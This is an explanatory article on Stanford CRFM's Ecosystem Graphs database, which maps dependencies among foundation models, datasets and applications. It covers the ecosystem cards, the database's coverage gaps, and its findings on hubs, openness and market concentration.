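# Ecosystem Graphs: Stanford's database of foundation models, their datasets and their applications

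## What is Ecosystem Graphs, and why was it built?

Ecosystem Graphs is a public database of what goes into modern AI systems and what people have built with them. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched it in March 2023. The name also refers to its documentation framework, the rules for what a record contains and how records link together. Five people designed it: Rishi Bommasani, Dilara Soylu and Percy Liang of Stanford, Kathleen Creel of Northeastern University, and Thomas Liao, who worked at the AI company Anthropic when the first paper came out and was listed on the second as an independent researcher.

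A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, introduced the term. Their examples were BERT and GPT-3, which work with text, and CLIP, which matches images with text. They chose the word "foundation" because such models are central but unfinished, and someone usually has to adapt them before they are useful. They also warned that when many products are built on the same model, all of them inherit its defects.

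The database covers three kinds of asset: datasets, models and applications. Datasets are collections of text, images or other material for training models, and applications are products or services that use those models. A dependency is a link between two assets, one of which was needed to build the other. The assets used to build something are upstream of it, and the assets built from it are downstream. Each entry has an ecosystem card, a structured record of facts such as the developer, size and licence.

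### From a photograph to an editing tool

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The example is a five-step chain that begins with people taking photographs, which they or others put on the web. By March 2023, litigants were arguing that the later steps infringed these people's rights.

In the second step, the German non-profit LAION compiled a dataset, LAION-5B (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022, *LAION-5B*). It started from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and extracted images with alt-text, the short description a web page can attach to a picture. It then used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each description fitted its image, and dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. LAION released the remaining 5.85 billion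 pairs as web addresses with captions and scores.

Bommasani and colleagues describe LAION's dataset as filtered for problematic content, which overstates the filtering. The largest cut removed images that didn't match their captions well enough. LAION did try to filter out illegal material, but it deliberately kept potentially offensive images and tagged them so that users could decide for themselves. It also strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research.

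Next, researchers at LMU Munich, Heidelberg University and the company RunwayML trained Stable Diffusion on a filtered version of LAION-5B, using 256 A100 chips. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, they trained the first version for 237,000 steps on the English part of the data, then for 194,000 more on 170 million high-resolution images. To turn the words of a prompt into numbers, Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder that the developers took ready-made from CLIP. CLIP models are therefore used at two points in the chain, to sort the data and to process prompts, and neither use is included in the five steps.

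Stability AI, a London start-up, then built Stable Diffusion Reimagine by replacing the text encoder with an image encoder, so the user supplies a picture instead of a written prompt. According to the company's launch announcement, *Stable Diffusion Reimagine*, the system encodes the whole source image and adds some noise, so no pixel of the original ends up in the result.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-unclip Model Card* describes an image-variation model that the company fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 2.1. A copy of the model's code page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Reimagine as the public demo. Reimagine therefore seems to be based on a later version than the one with the 256 chips, though the authors use one name for both.

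The last step is the user, who could try Stability AI's Reimagine on Clipdrop, an image-editing service. Someone who uploaded a photo of a bedroom, for example, could get back several differently furnished ones. Stability AI added a filter against inappropriate requests and asked for feedback. Clipdrop said it had more than 15 million users when Stability AI bought it that same month, Krystal Hu reported for Reuters. No scientific paper explained the technique, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion Reimagine generates variations of existing images*, so outsiders tracing the product back to its data had to work from blog posts, model cards and code.

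Bommasani and colleagues use car recalls to explain why it is useful to trace which models and products depend on a dataset. When a batch of brakes turns out to be faulty, there is a procedure for recalling every car that has them, and the US road-safety agency has recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966. They asked how the developers of Stable Diffusion, the companies building on it and the users would find out if someone showed that an attacker had planted bad data in LAION-5B.

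A version of this soon happened. Links to suspected child sexual abuse material turned up in LAION-5B, and in 2024 LAION released a cleaned replacement of about 5.5 billion pairs, as *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts. Cleaning a dataset doesn't change models already trained on the old version. A map of dependencies can't repair those models either, but an investigator could use it to find them.

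### Products spread while disclosure shrank

The timing of the launch had much to do with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released days earlier. Companies were quickly adding foundation models to their products. In the week of 13 March 2023 alone, they announced more than a dozen products that depended on GPT-4, whose early customers included Morgan Stanley, Khan Academy, Duolingo and Stripe. At the same time, the launch post, *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Liao and Liang), warned that "transparency is on the decline".

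Their main example was OpenAI's own account of the model, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then tuned with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the make-up of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety. It promised to share further details with some outside parties who could advise it on how much to publish.

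The database recorded less about GPT-4 than about GPT-3, which was announced in 2020. GPT-3's card listed 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) and a figure for the computing used. GPT-4's card gave its size as "unknown" and listed no upstream datasets or models. The same was true of the card for Anthropic's Claude, which came out the same week as GPT-4.

One company's report doesn't establish a trend, and the launch post includes no measurements over time. Developers were also secretive about data before GPT-4. In 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs described the training data of its Jurassic-1 models in a single sentence, and in 2022 Schuhmann and colleagues complained that none of the large datasets behind the leading image-text models was public. With GPT-4, however, the most prominent developer in the field openly declined, as a matter of policy, to disclose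 even the size of its flagship model. The worry in the launch post has held up since. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, finds that the company documents its later ones through a more fragmented mix of system cards, launch posts and model pages.

A great deal of information was already public, but it was scattered across papers, press releases and news stories. CRFM bet that collecting it in one place would make it much more useful. CRFM could not make OpenAI publish anything, and where a developer has kept an asset entirely private, the database can only record that the information is missing.

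### What earlier methods left out

Researchers already had several ways of making AI less opaque. One was to test a model on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. Some benchmarks measure accuracy, others look for failures, and CRFM's own HELM scores language models on many qualities at once. But benchmarks mostly describe a model in isolation. Testing how well Stable Diffusion draws, for example, doesn't show who has built products on it.

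Datasheets for datasets and model cards, both proposed in 2018, come closer. They are standard forms on which developers explain how they made something and what it is for. Each form covers a single asset. On Stable Diffusion's card, which is fairly good, the developers name the LAION data, warn that it contains adult material, and restrict the model to research purposes, including creative tools. But a card written at release can't list what other people later build, and Reimagine isn't on this one. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers had adopted such forms mainly for research work, and say they knew of no general-purpose equivalent for applications.

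There was also a large critical literature on values and power in AI, which discussed broad themes and used particular systems mostly as illustrations. Ecosystem Graphs was meant to supply such work with facts.

The nearest model for a map of dependencies was the software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a piece of software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency promotes these inventories so that, for instance, a buyer can check whether a product contains a library with a known flaw. The Ecosystem Graphs paper credits them as an inspiration without criticizing them. However, they were made for ordinary software, and foundation models needed their own record to cover important questions such as what developers filtered out of the training data or who may build on the model.

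Ecosystem Graphs takes its focus on context from model cards and its focus on components from software inventories. Its creators also filled in the forms themselves, which most proposers of documentation schemes had not done.

### Why the map shows assets and not companies

Ecosystem Graphs starts with assets (datasets, models and applications), whereas an economist mapping an industry would normally start with its firms. Bommasani and colleagues call this choice "fairly techno-centric" but defend it on practical grounds. There were few enough assets to track, hundreds or perhaps thousands. Assets are also distinctive, since Stable Diffusion and GPT-4 are not interchangeable the way barrels of oil are. And a single asset can shape how people see an organisation, as Stable Diffusion did for Stability AI.

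The Stable Diffusion example supports organizing the database by asset more strongly than the paper suggests. According to the paper, two universities and RunwayML trained the model, yet the public associates it with Stability AI. A map of companies could easily have repeated that mistake. Clipdrop is a similar case. Stability AI sold it to the writing-software company Jasper in a deal that closed on 20 February 2024, less than a year after buying it. When an asset is sold, a record organized by asset needs only a new name in one field.

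The argument from numbers is weaker because it holds only for the assets CRFM chooses to record. By the project's own count, the sharing site Hugging Face alone has more than 150,000 models, and over 50 new assets appeared in a single week of May 2024.

The authors concede that starting from organisations has advantages. Economists can compare sectors, since every sector has firms but few have anything like a training dataset. They can also measure more, because the law requires firms to disclose information about themselves that nobody has to disclose about a model. Sociologists who study power tend to look for it in institutions, which own assets, sign contracts and set terms.

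The database shows dependencies between organisations indirectly, through their assets. Bing depends on GPT-4, so Microsoft depends on OpenAI. This works less well when one organisation owns another. The annotators list the programming assistant Copilot under GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so a simple count by organisation would miss the connection to Microsoft. Investments and exclusive contracts also don't appear as links between assets.

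### From 262 assets to 568

Two papers describe the project. The first, a preprint from March 2023, was subtitled "The Social Footprint of Foundation Models". Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2024) presented the second, *Ecosystem Graphs*, at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, with a new subtitle about documenting a supply chain. The database more than doubled in size between the two papers.

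| | 16 March 2023 | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 64 (24%) | 112 (20%) |
| Models | 128 (49%) | 359 (63%) |
| Applications | 70 (27%) | 97 (17%) |
| All assets | 262 | 568 |
| Organisations | 63 | 117 |

Models made up 231 of the database's net gain of 306 assets, and applications only 27. The number of models nearly tripled, while the number of applications rose by less than 40%.

Applications fell from more than a quarter of the record to about a sixth while companies were adding AI to products of every kind. This decline is at odds with the project's purpose. Both papers argue that products determine much of the direct impact of foundation models, and they present attention to applications as one of the things that distinguish the framework from datasheets and model cards.

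This is probably because applications are harder to document. The team checked new research papers every day, and those papers introduce models and datasets. Companies announce products, often mentioning only "generative AI" or OpenAI without naming the model. The shares in the table therefore reflect what the annotators could find and chose to enter, and are a poor guide to how many products were in use.

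## How are assets chosen, described and linked?

Ecosystem Graphs contains a set of assets, A. Each asset a has a type, T(a), which is dataset, model or application. It also has a set of dependencies, D(a), which are the assets its developers needed to build it. If b is in D(a), an arrow runs from b to a.

Bommasani and colleagues give the language model BLOOMZ as an example. Its developers further trained an existing model, BLOOM, on the xP3 dataset, so D(BLOOMZ) = {BLOOM, xP3}.

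Annotators record only each asset's dependencies, but readers can also use these records to find which assets depend on it. The direct dependents of an asset b are all the assets that have b among their dependencies, or {a ∈ A : b ∈ D(a)}. Repeating this step for each new dependent gives everything downstream of b. For LAION-5B, the first round adds Stable Diffusion and the second adds Stable Diffusion Reimagine. The search ends when a round adds nothing new. Someone could use this method to find which products would be affected if OpenAI's API, its paid interface for developers, went down, a question raised in Bommasani and colleagues' launch post.

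Chains don't always run from dataset to model to application. Google Search, an application, uses the Google language model MUM and supplies facts to the chatbot Sparrow. A model can also be upstream of a dataset. LAION used CLIP to filter its images, so by the definition CLIP belongs in D(LAION-5B).

One company depends on another if any of its assets depends on something the other company made, as Microsoft depends on OpenAI through Bing. Counting only direct links can miss such a relationship. Microsoft Word includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 API, so Word is linked directly to another Microsoft product and only indirectly to OpenAI.

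The definition covers assets "required" to build something, but annotators are told to record the ones the developers used, which may not all have been required. Stable Diffusion's developers used LAION-5B, for example, but they might have managed with another large collection of captioned images. A link in the graph is therefore good evidence that the developers used an asset, but only weak evidence that it was irreplaceable.

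### From a new release to a published entry

Bommasani and colleagues found assets manually. Their 2024 paper explains that they checked new papers daily on arXiv, where researchers post work before formal publication. For products, and for models without a paper, they followed known developers' blogs and social media accounts and read news about them. In 2023 they also used press releases and lists of venture capital investments, and they called the process "somewhat ad hoc".

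The team then selected assets that were socially salient, had an outsized impact, or represented a broader class of assets. The database includes music models because they met the third criterion, though they might not have met the other two.

To add an asset, an annotator created an entry in a YAML file, a plain-text file of named fields and their values. The annotator filled in what public sources supported, including the asset's dependencies, and submitted the entry to the project's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Before the entry was published, a maintainer checked that it was correct and consistent with earlier ones. Outsiders could submit entries the same way, and the team later added an online form for people without a GitHub account.

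GitHub keeps old versions of each file and the discussion about them, much as Wikipedia does. This is useful because the facts about an asset can change after its release. Microsoft, for example, released its Phi-2 model and later switched it to the open-source MIT licence.

The website shows the entries as a table and as a graph. Users can search and filter the table or download it as a spreadsheet. A start-up could use the table to find video models whose licences allow commercial products. In the graph, users can zoom in on a group of assets and click a node to open its card. If an annotator names a dependency that has no card yet, the site draws a stub, a node with only a name. On 16 March 2023 the graph had 356 dependencies for 262 nodes, or about 1.4 per node.

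### Why an entry lists parents and not children

An annotator records what an asset depends on (its parents), and the software works out what depends on it (its children). Parents are easier to record because they are mostly settled by the time a product launches, and the launch announcement is an obvious place to look for them. An annotator listing ChatGPT's children would have had to keep adding to the list, because developers kept building on ChatGPT long after its release.

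A model's list of children is only as complete as the database's coverage of everything built on it. If nobody adds a product, or if the company says only that the product uses "generative AI", the model's card won't list it.

Small variants of models are especially easy to miss. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) points out that a developer may report the emissions from training a base model, but emissions from the fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions that others make from it typically go untracked. Adding up the emissions figures in Ecosystem Graphs would also leave out most of these versions, because they are too obscure to pass the inclusion tests.

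### The thirty fields of an ecosystem card

The team took its first list of fields from datasheets and model cards, then revised it while annotating 50 assets. It favoured facts that connect an asset to others. Where an asset already had good documentation, its card would link to that instead of repeating it. The 2023 version had 30 fields in three groups.

| Group | For every asset | For some types only |
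|---|---|---|
| Basic (12) | Name, organisation, description, date created, web address | Datasets: datasheet, sample. Models: model card. Datasets and models: modality (such as text or images), size, analysis. Applications: type of output |
| Construction (8) | Dependencies, quality control | Datasets: what the developers included, what they excluded. Models: training emissions, training time, training hardware. Applications: how the developers adapted the model |
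| Downstream (10) | Access, licence, intended uses, prohibited uses, monitoring, feedback | Applications: terms of service, monthly active users, user distribution, known failures |

Each asset has a card that uses some of the database's 30 fields. A card for a dataset or a model has 20 fields and a card for an application has 19, including 13 that are common to all three types. For each field, the annotator enters a short value, such as the name of a licence, and can add an explanation or a source.

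Some of the construction fields record what developers did with an asset's ingredients, which a list of the ingredients would leave out. The "excluded" field, for example, describes what was filtered out of a dataset. Developers often remove "toxic" text with a list of banned words, which can also remove harmless writing by and about LGBTQ+ people. A researcher studying how a model handles LGBTQ+ topics would want to know about the filter as well as the dataset's name.

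The downstream fields include who may use an asset, whether the developer can monitor how others use it, and how users can report problems. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers' statements about intended and prohibited uses were uneven, and for some assets they could find no licence or terms of service.

Only applications have a field for known failures, even though the paper's argument for tracing dependencies is about a poisoned dataset. An annotator who wanted to note the illegal images found in LAION-5B would have had to use a more general field, such as "analysis".

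### The card for GPT-3

GPT-3's card shows how much detail a card can include when a developer is fairly forthcoming. Links at the top go to the neighboring nodes, upstream to what OpenAI used to build GPT-3 and downstream to what people have built with it. The listed size, 175 billion parameters, is that of the largest model in the GPT-3 family.

The card lists 3,640 petaflop/s-days under "training time", which is an amount of computing, not a length of time. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. A machine running at 10 petaflop/s would need 364 days for this, and one running at 100 petaflop/s would need about 36.

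The card gives training emissions as 552.1 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent. This is an estimate, and the decimal place makes it look more exact than it is. Truthout's *Report on ChatGPT Model's Emissions Offers Rare Glimpse of AI's Climate Impacts* cites a figure about 9% lower, 502 tonnes, from the AI Index, another Stanford publication, which collects statistics about AI each year. It is worth checking the explanation attached to such a number before using it.

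The downstream fields list access to GPT-3 as limited, because outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's API. They list the licence as exclusive; OpenAI had licensed the model to Microsoft in 2020. For prohibited uses, the card refers to the API's usage guidelines.

### What "none" and "unknown" mean

Many fields have no answer, and the reasons differ. In 2023 Bommasani and colleagues used four codes:

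- **None:** the annotator looked for the information and didn't find any.
- **Unknown:** the information must exist, but the annotator couldn't find it.
- **Empty:** nobody has filled in the field yet.
- **Not applicable:** the field makes no sense for this asset.

The difference between "none" and "unknown" depends on the field. A developer may never have written a model card, so a missing one is "none". Training a model always has an emissions figure, even if it is zero, so a missing figure is "unknown". The authors suggest that, across the database, many "unknown" entries would indicate secrecy and many "none" entries immature practices, such as releasing a model without documentation.

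The "unknown" code works well for a field like size. OpenAI certainly knows how many parameters GPT-4 has, so "unknown" on that card means the company chose not to disclose it. The code works less well for emissions, which some developers may never have measured. "None" is also ambiguous, since the annotator could have missed an existing document. Counts of "unknown" and "none" are therefore a rough guide to secrecy and immaturity.

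The 2024 paper describes only "none" and "unknown", but new entries still start out empty. Anyone analysing the data therefore has to avoid mistaking an entry that hasn't been filled in yet for information the developer hasn't disclosed.

### A few hundred assets out of 150,000

In March 2023 the database listed 128 models, while Hugging Face hosted at least 150,000 models and over 20,000 datasets. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria for inclusion are "imprecise and subjective". They argue that a complete graph would be too much work to annotate and too cluttered to use, and say they preferred to include too much rather than too little. In 2024 they added that they were generally willing to include an asset on request.

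The practical argument for being selective is convincing, because most of those 150,000 models matter to very few people and a map with all of them would be hard to read. But the tests set no threshold, such as a minimum number of users or downloads, so two careful annotators could disagree about the same asset. The requirement to represent each broader class also conflicts with the other two tests, because it adds assets when their field would otherwise be missing. The database is therefore a reasonable guide to well-known assets but a poor sample for calculating percentages.

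### Merged nodes and identical arrows

A node often stands for several assets. Llama 3, Meta's family of language models, has one node, although Meta released the largest version after the smallest. "English Wikipedia" is also a single node, although developers who train on it probably don't all use the same articles. Bommasani and colleagues put usefulness ahead of faithfulness here, and say they can split a node if a distinction turns out to matter.

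Developers have filtered The Pile, a large text dataset, in different ways, but the graph represents all the versions as one node. If one version had to be recalled because it contained harmful documents, the graph would point to every model trained on any version. An investigator could start from that list, but would have to check the original papers to rule out the models that weren't affected. Splitting the node afterwards would require the same research.

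The arrows have a similar problem, as they show only that one asset depends on another, not how. BLOOMZ started from BLOOM's parameters. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder as one component. Sparrow gets information from Google Search while it is running. The arrows look the same in all three cases, though a flaw would spread very differently in each.

Ecosystem Graphs says that its ecosystem cards supply the missing context through fields such as quality control and adaptation. This helps, but those fields describe nodes, not links. When a product has several parents, the reader has to work out from the text which remark applies to which parent. A label on each link, such as "training data" or "component", would have been a fairly simple addition.

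### Assets that nobody has disclosed

Every fact in the database is supposed to have a public source. The maintainers check that the entry matches the source and that the source is reliable. These checks guard against invented entries and careless copying, but they can't establish whether a developer's own account is true, and they don't help when the developer has published nothing.

Bommasani and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for assets that must exist but that the public knows essentially nothing about, such as GPT-4's training data. Sometimes there is just enough information to create a node. AI21 Labs said little about the training data for its Jurassic-1 models except that it contained 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the annotators made a node called "Jurassic-1 training dataset" and left most of it blank.

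Other gaps can't be marked this way. Google doesn't disclose many of the models in its search engine, so outsiders can't tell how many nodes are missing. When a company says its product uses OpenAI's technology without naming a model, annotators know that a link exists but not which model the product should be linked to.

As a remedy, the Ecosystem Graphs paper proposes that each major developer appoint someone to keep its entries up to date. It argues that companies could publish more without losing much, since their competitors already know much of what they withhold from the public. It also suggests that developers might one day verify facts that had not been public before. A company's representative would know far more than an outside annotator, but would also have an interest in making the company look good. Under the existing rule, readers can look up the source of a claim, which they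 could not do if the company were simply vouching for itself.

Outsiders can also look for better public sources. *AI Supply Chains* (Cen, 2025) describes another Stanford project that maps dependencies in the AI industry, using sources that include companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The law requires these filings, so they may reveal relationships that a company would leave out of a blog post. They are more likely to cover contracts and suppliers than the contents of a training dataset.

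### Missing Korean models

The team relied mostly on English-language sources, and this affected which countries' models it found. In the 2024 paper, Bommasani and colleagues write that South Korean government representatives contacted them to help add Korean models that English-language Western media hadn't covered.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) used the database to count the foundation models that each country released in 2023. The United States had 109, China 20 and the United Kingdom 8. South Korea wasn't among the 14 places on the chart. According to a footnote, the database might undercount models from South Korea and China, but Asia Business Daily's *Stanford AI Index 2024 Report* reported that South Korea had no achievements in developing foundation models that year.

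In *Where is our AI command center?*, a newspaper column, Kim, a computer scientist at the Korean university KAIST, wrote that South Korea's science ministry and some experts questioned the data. Kim thought the country should publicise its work abroad instead of correcting foreign reports. More publicity in English would certainly have made the annotators' job easier, but the error also resulted from the method. The codes for missing data apply to fields within an entry, and a model that nobody has found has no entry. In a chart of countries, a country whose models weren't found therefore looks the same as a country that has none.

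Other trackers have also omitted models. In April 2026 the ministry complained about omissions from that year's AI Index, this time from a separate count of "notable" models. DigitalToday (2026) reported that the number of South Korean models released in 2025 would rise from five to eight.

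## What did it show about concentration and openness?

The first version of the database already had a few hubs, assets that unusually many others directly depend on. In March 2023 Bommasani and colleagues highlighted four: The Pile, P3, PaLM and the ChatGPT API. They suggested that economists could study hubs for signs of consolidating power, and policymakers could use them to decide which assets to check most carefully for safety and security.

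### The four hubs of 2023

The research group EleutherAI made The Pile, a text dataset. Models from EleutherAI itself, Meta, Microsoft, Stanford, Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Russian company Yandex depended on it. These organisations had therefore trained on much of the same text, and a defect in it could have affected all of them. But EleutherAI gained little commercial power from this, because anyone with a copy could keep using it without EleutherAI's help.

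P3 is a collection of prompts for instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks written as instructions so that it follows requests better. Some developers trained models on P3 directly, and others included it in larger instruction-tuning datasets. Models trained on those larger datasets depend on P3 indirectly, so a count of direct links understates P3's reach.

A large part of Google's research depended on its language model PaLM, which it used to build many later models. These included PaLM-E for vision, PaLM-SayCan for robotics, Minerva for reasoning and Med-PaLM for medicine. Google had also just announced an API for PaLM, so other companies could soon depend on it too.

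Companies in many industries built products on the ChatGPT API. Of the four hubs, it probably gave its owner the most control over those who built on it, because OpenAI runs the model on its own servers and can change the price, the rules or the model itself.

A hub appears in the graph only if the developers who depend on it disclose this. The card for KOSMOS-1, a Microsoft model from February 2023, listed six datasets, including The Pile. The cards for GPT-4 and Claude listed none, so even if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on The Pile, the graph would not have linked them. The number of models linked to The Pile is therefore a minimum, and a dataset used mainly by companies that don't disclose their data could have been just as important without appearing as a hub.

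### OpenAI's lead over Anthropic

Bommasani and colleagues also found that many more applications depended on OpenAI's language models than on Anthropic's, although the models performed similarly on benchmarks. They took this as a sign that the models differed in their impact on society.

They gave no counts, however, and OpenAI's head start may explain much of the gap. Developers had been building on GPT-3 for years, while Anthropic opened Claude to outside developers in the same week as the snapshot. Annotators were also more likely to hear about products that used the more famous company's models.

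### How one fault can reach many products

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors look for "algorithmic monocultures", in which many products share an upstream asset. The graph helps by showing which assets have many dependents.

How quickly a fault affects products, and for how long, depends on the kind of fault. If the ChatGPT API goes down, products that rely on it and have no back-up supplier stop working immediately and recover when OpenAI restores the service. Poisoned training data, as in the LAION-5B scenario, reaches products more slowly, through the models trained on it, and its effects last longer.

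A shared model can also fail the same person repeatedly. As an invented example, suppose three employers use AI to screen job applicants, and each system wrongly rejects 5% of good candidates. If the errors are independent, a good candidate has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being rejected by all three (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If all three use the same model and it makes the same errors each time, the chance is 1 in 20. Each employer's error rate is 5% in both cases, so an audit of one employer wouldn't reveal the problem.

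An investigator can also follow the links upstream. If several products develop the same fault, the graph may show an asset they share. But somebody has to collect the complaints first. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that foundation models had no system for reporting such incidents and no equivalent of the road-safety agency that oversees car recalls.

### 42% open, or 66%?

*AI Foundation Models* (2023), a review by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, includes a table of 160 models from the database as of 16 August 2023. The regulator treated a model as open mainly if the public could get its weights. It listed 68 models as open, 60 as closed and 31 as limited. The remaining model, Suno's Bark, has no access status in the table. Open models made up 42.5% of the total, close to the 42% that Bommasani and colleagues reported.

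Google and DeepMind, which have the same parent company, made 51 of the 160 models and 40 of the 60 closed ones. Without their models, the open share would have been 54%. The open share also depends partly on how annotators divide systems into entries. Some Google and DeepMind systems had several. Google's music generator MusicLM had three, two of them for its components, while Meta's Llama 2 had one for all its sizes.

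Apache 2.0 was the most common licence, with 35 models. That is half of the 70 models with a licence on record, but only 22% of all 160, since the licence was unknown for 84 and another 6 had none. Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, but some other licences don't, so a business can't necessarily build a product on a model whose weights are public. The Competition and Markets Authority warned that companies might have few suitably licensed options among the best models.

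Stanford HAI used the same database for the 2024 AI Index and found a much higher share of open models. Of the 149 foundation models released in 2023, it counted 98 as open (66%), 23 as limited and 28 as available only to their developers. The shares differ mainly because the AI Index counted one year's releases, while the regulator counted models from all years.

| Count | Models | Open | Open share |
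|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and Markets Authority, all years to 16 August 2023 | 160 | 68 | 42.5% |
| Stanford HAI, released in 2021 | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| Stanford HAI, released in 2022 | 72 | 32 | 44% |
| Stanford HAI, released in 2023 | 149 | 98 | 66% |
| The last three rows combined | 248 | 139 | 56% |

Combining the three years brings the AI Index's share down to 56%, which closes a bit less than half the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the regulator's August cut-off. By the time of the AI Index, the database had at least 139 open models, about twice as many as the regulator had counted. Some of the additional models were released in the last months of 2023, and annotators may have added others late.

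The regulator's next count was harder to interpret because nearly 50 models had no stated status. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), developers had released over 120 models since September 2023, of which 52 were open and 21 closed or limited. Open models were therefore 71% of those with a stated status but at most 43% of all the new models, and either figure could be quoted as the share of new models that are open.

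### Who made the models

The AI Index also used the database to count models by developer. Companies alone produced 108 of the 149 models from 2023, or 72.5%, and universities alone produced 28. Stanford HAI credited Google with 18 models, Meta with 11, Microsoft with 9 and OpenAI with 7. The most productive university, UC Berkeley, had 3.

Between 2019 and 2023, the United States had 182 models, China 30 and the United Kingdom 21. A model with contributors from institutions in several countries counts once for each country, so the country figures for 2023 add up to 157 even though there were 149 models.

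These counts support the claim that companies, especially American ones, released most of the well-known models, but they are a poor measure of any one developer's importance. In 2023 the start-up Together released five models and Anthropic four, but this doesn't mean that Together had more users or influence.

### More open models, but the same leaders

The share of models that are open can rise while their share of use barely changes. Suppose a database lists ten models, four of them open, that together get 1,000 requests a day. Two popular closed models handle 900 of those requests, the other four closed models 60, and the open models 40. If developers then release ten small open models that get one request a day each, the open share of models rises from 40% to 70%, but the open share of requests rises only from 4% to about 5%.

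| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | 4 of 10 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Requests to open models | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 50 of 1,010 (5%) |
| Requests to the two leaders | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,010 (89%) |

The share of open models rose from 2022 to 2023 because their number tripled, from 32 to 98. The number of models released with no outside access stayed the same, at 28 each year.

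The database couldn't show how much people used each model. The Competition and Markets Authority looked for systematic data on usage, users or revenue and found none. It added that many of the listed models were proofs of concept that might never earn anything. The counts also don't measure computing power, since a small university model and GPT-4 each count once.

Later estimates suggest that usage was much more concentrated than the list of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. *State of AI* (2026) studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. It found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models combined high prices with high usage, while open models such as DeepSeek and Mistral mostly handled large volumes of cheaper work. However, OpenRouter's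 customers may not be typical, and many companies buy directly from developers.

### New hubs on Hugging Face

Researchers now have much better data on open models, because Hugging Face records downloads and lets developers who upload a model name the one they based it on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on the site. One of its family trees starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which has 146 derivatives. Only 18 of them were made directly from IBM's model: 5 fine-tuned versions and 13 quantizations, which are compressed copies that need less memory. The other 128 were made from those 18 or their descendants.

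Longpre and colleagues studied the download history of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. For many of their results, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, since outdated software often fetches these automatically. They measured concentration partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. The index is 0.5 if two developers split the market equally and 0.1 if ten do.

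Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads of open models. Concentration then fell as volunteers and individual users made their own versions of Stable Diffusion, and rose again in 2025 with the success of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen (part of Alibaba). The database's four hubs of March 2023 date from the period when downloads were spreading out. The hubs alone would have given a misleading idea of that trend, but they don't contradict it, because the database tracked what developers built on and also included closed models.

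*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) comes closer to measuring hubs because it counts which language models developers adapt. It excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to run on personal computers. The most popular base changed twice in just over two years. Mistral's models accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024. By February 2026, Qwen had 69% and Llama 11%.

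*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Qwen made up nearly half of the open-weight models researchers used in the papers it examined, and that Chinese models, including Qwen, made up 60.5%. However, 56% of the 2026 papers that used only one family of models still used a closed one.

The leader depends on whether you count downloads or usage. Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026 and Llama had 476 million. But among open models on OpenRouter in January, DeepSeek had 31% of the text processed, the phone maker Xiaomi had 27%, and Llama had 0%. Lambert and Brand argue that downloads and usage are strongly correlated, which holds for the overall shift from American to Chinese models but clearly not for every developer.

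Download counts also favour small models, because automated tests download them repeatedly, while a company can download a large model once and serve millions of people with it. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined.

Companies that repackage models also make it harder to tell whose models people are really using. One group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, mostly by converting other developers' models into more convenient formats. Researchers have to trace each copy back to its original, as Longpre and colleagues did for some of their results. Ecosystem Graphs records the same kind of link by hand.

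These measurements support the early finding that a large share of what others build depends on a few assets, but the leading assets have changed. Gemini seems to have taken over PaLM's role inside Google. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2024 that Gemini was in every Google product with two billion users. Hugging Face data can't show whether the ChatGPT API is still as important, because API customers never download the model.

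Lambert's publication, Interconnects, still selects some models by hand. It now updates its download and derivative figures daily, but its staff chose the 792 models in its more detailed catalogue, according to *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*.

### Open weights with less disclosure

The rising share of open models in the AI Index referred to models with public weights, which can still have secret training data. Longpre and colleagues found that, in their sample of popular models, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

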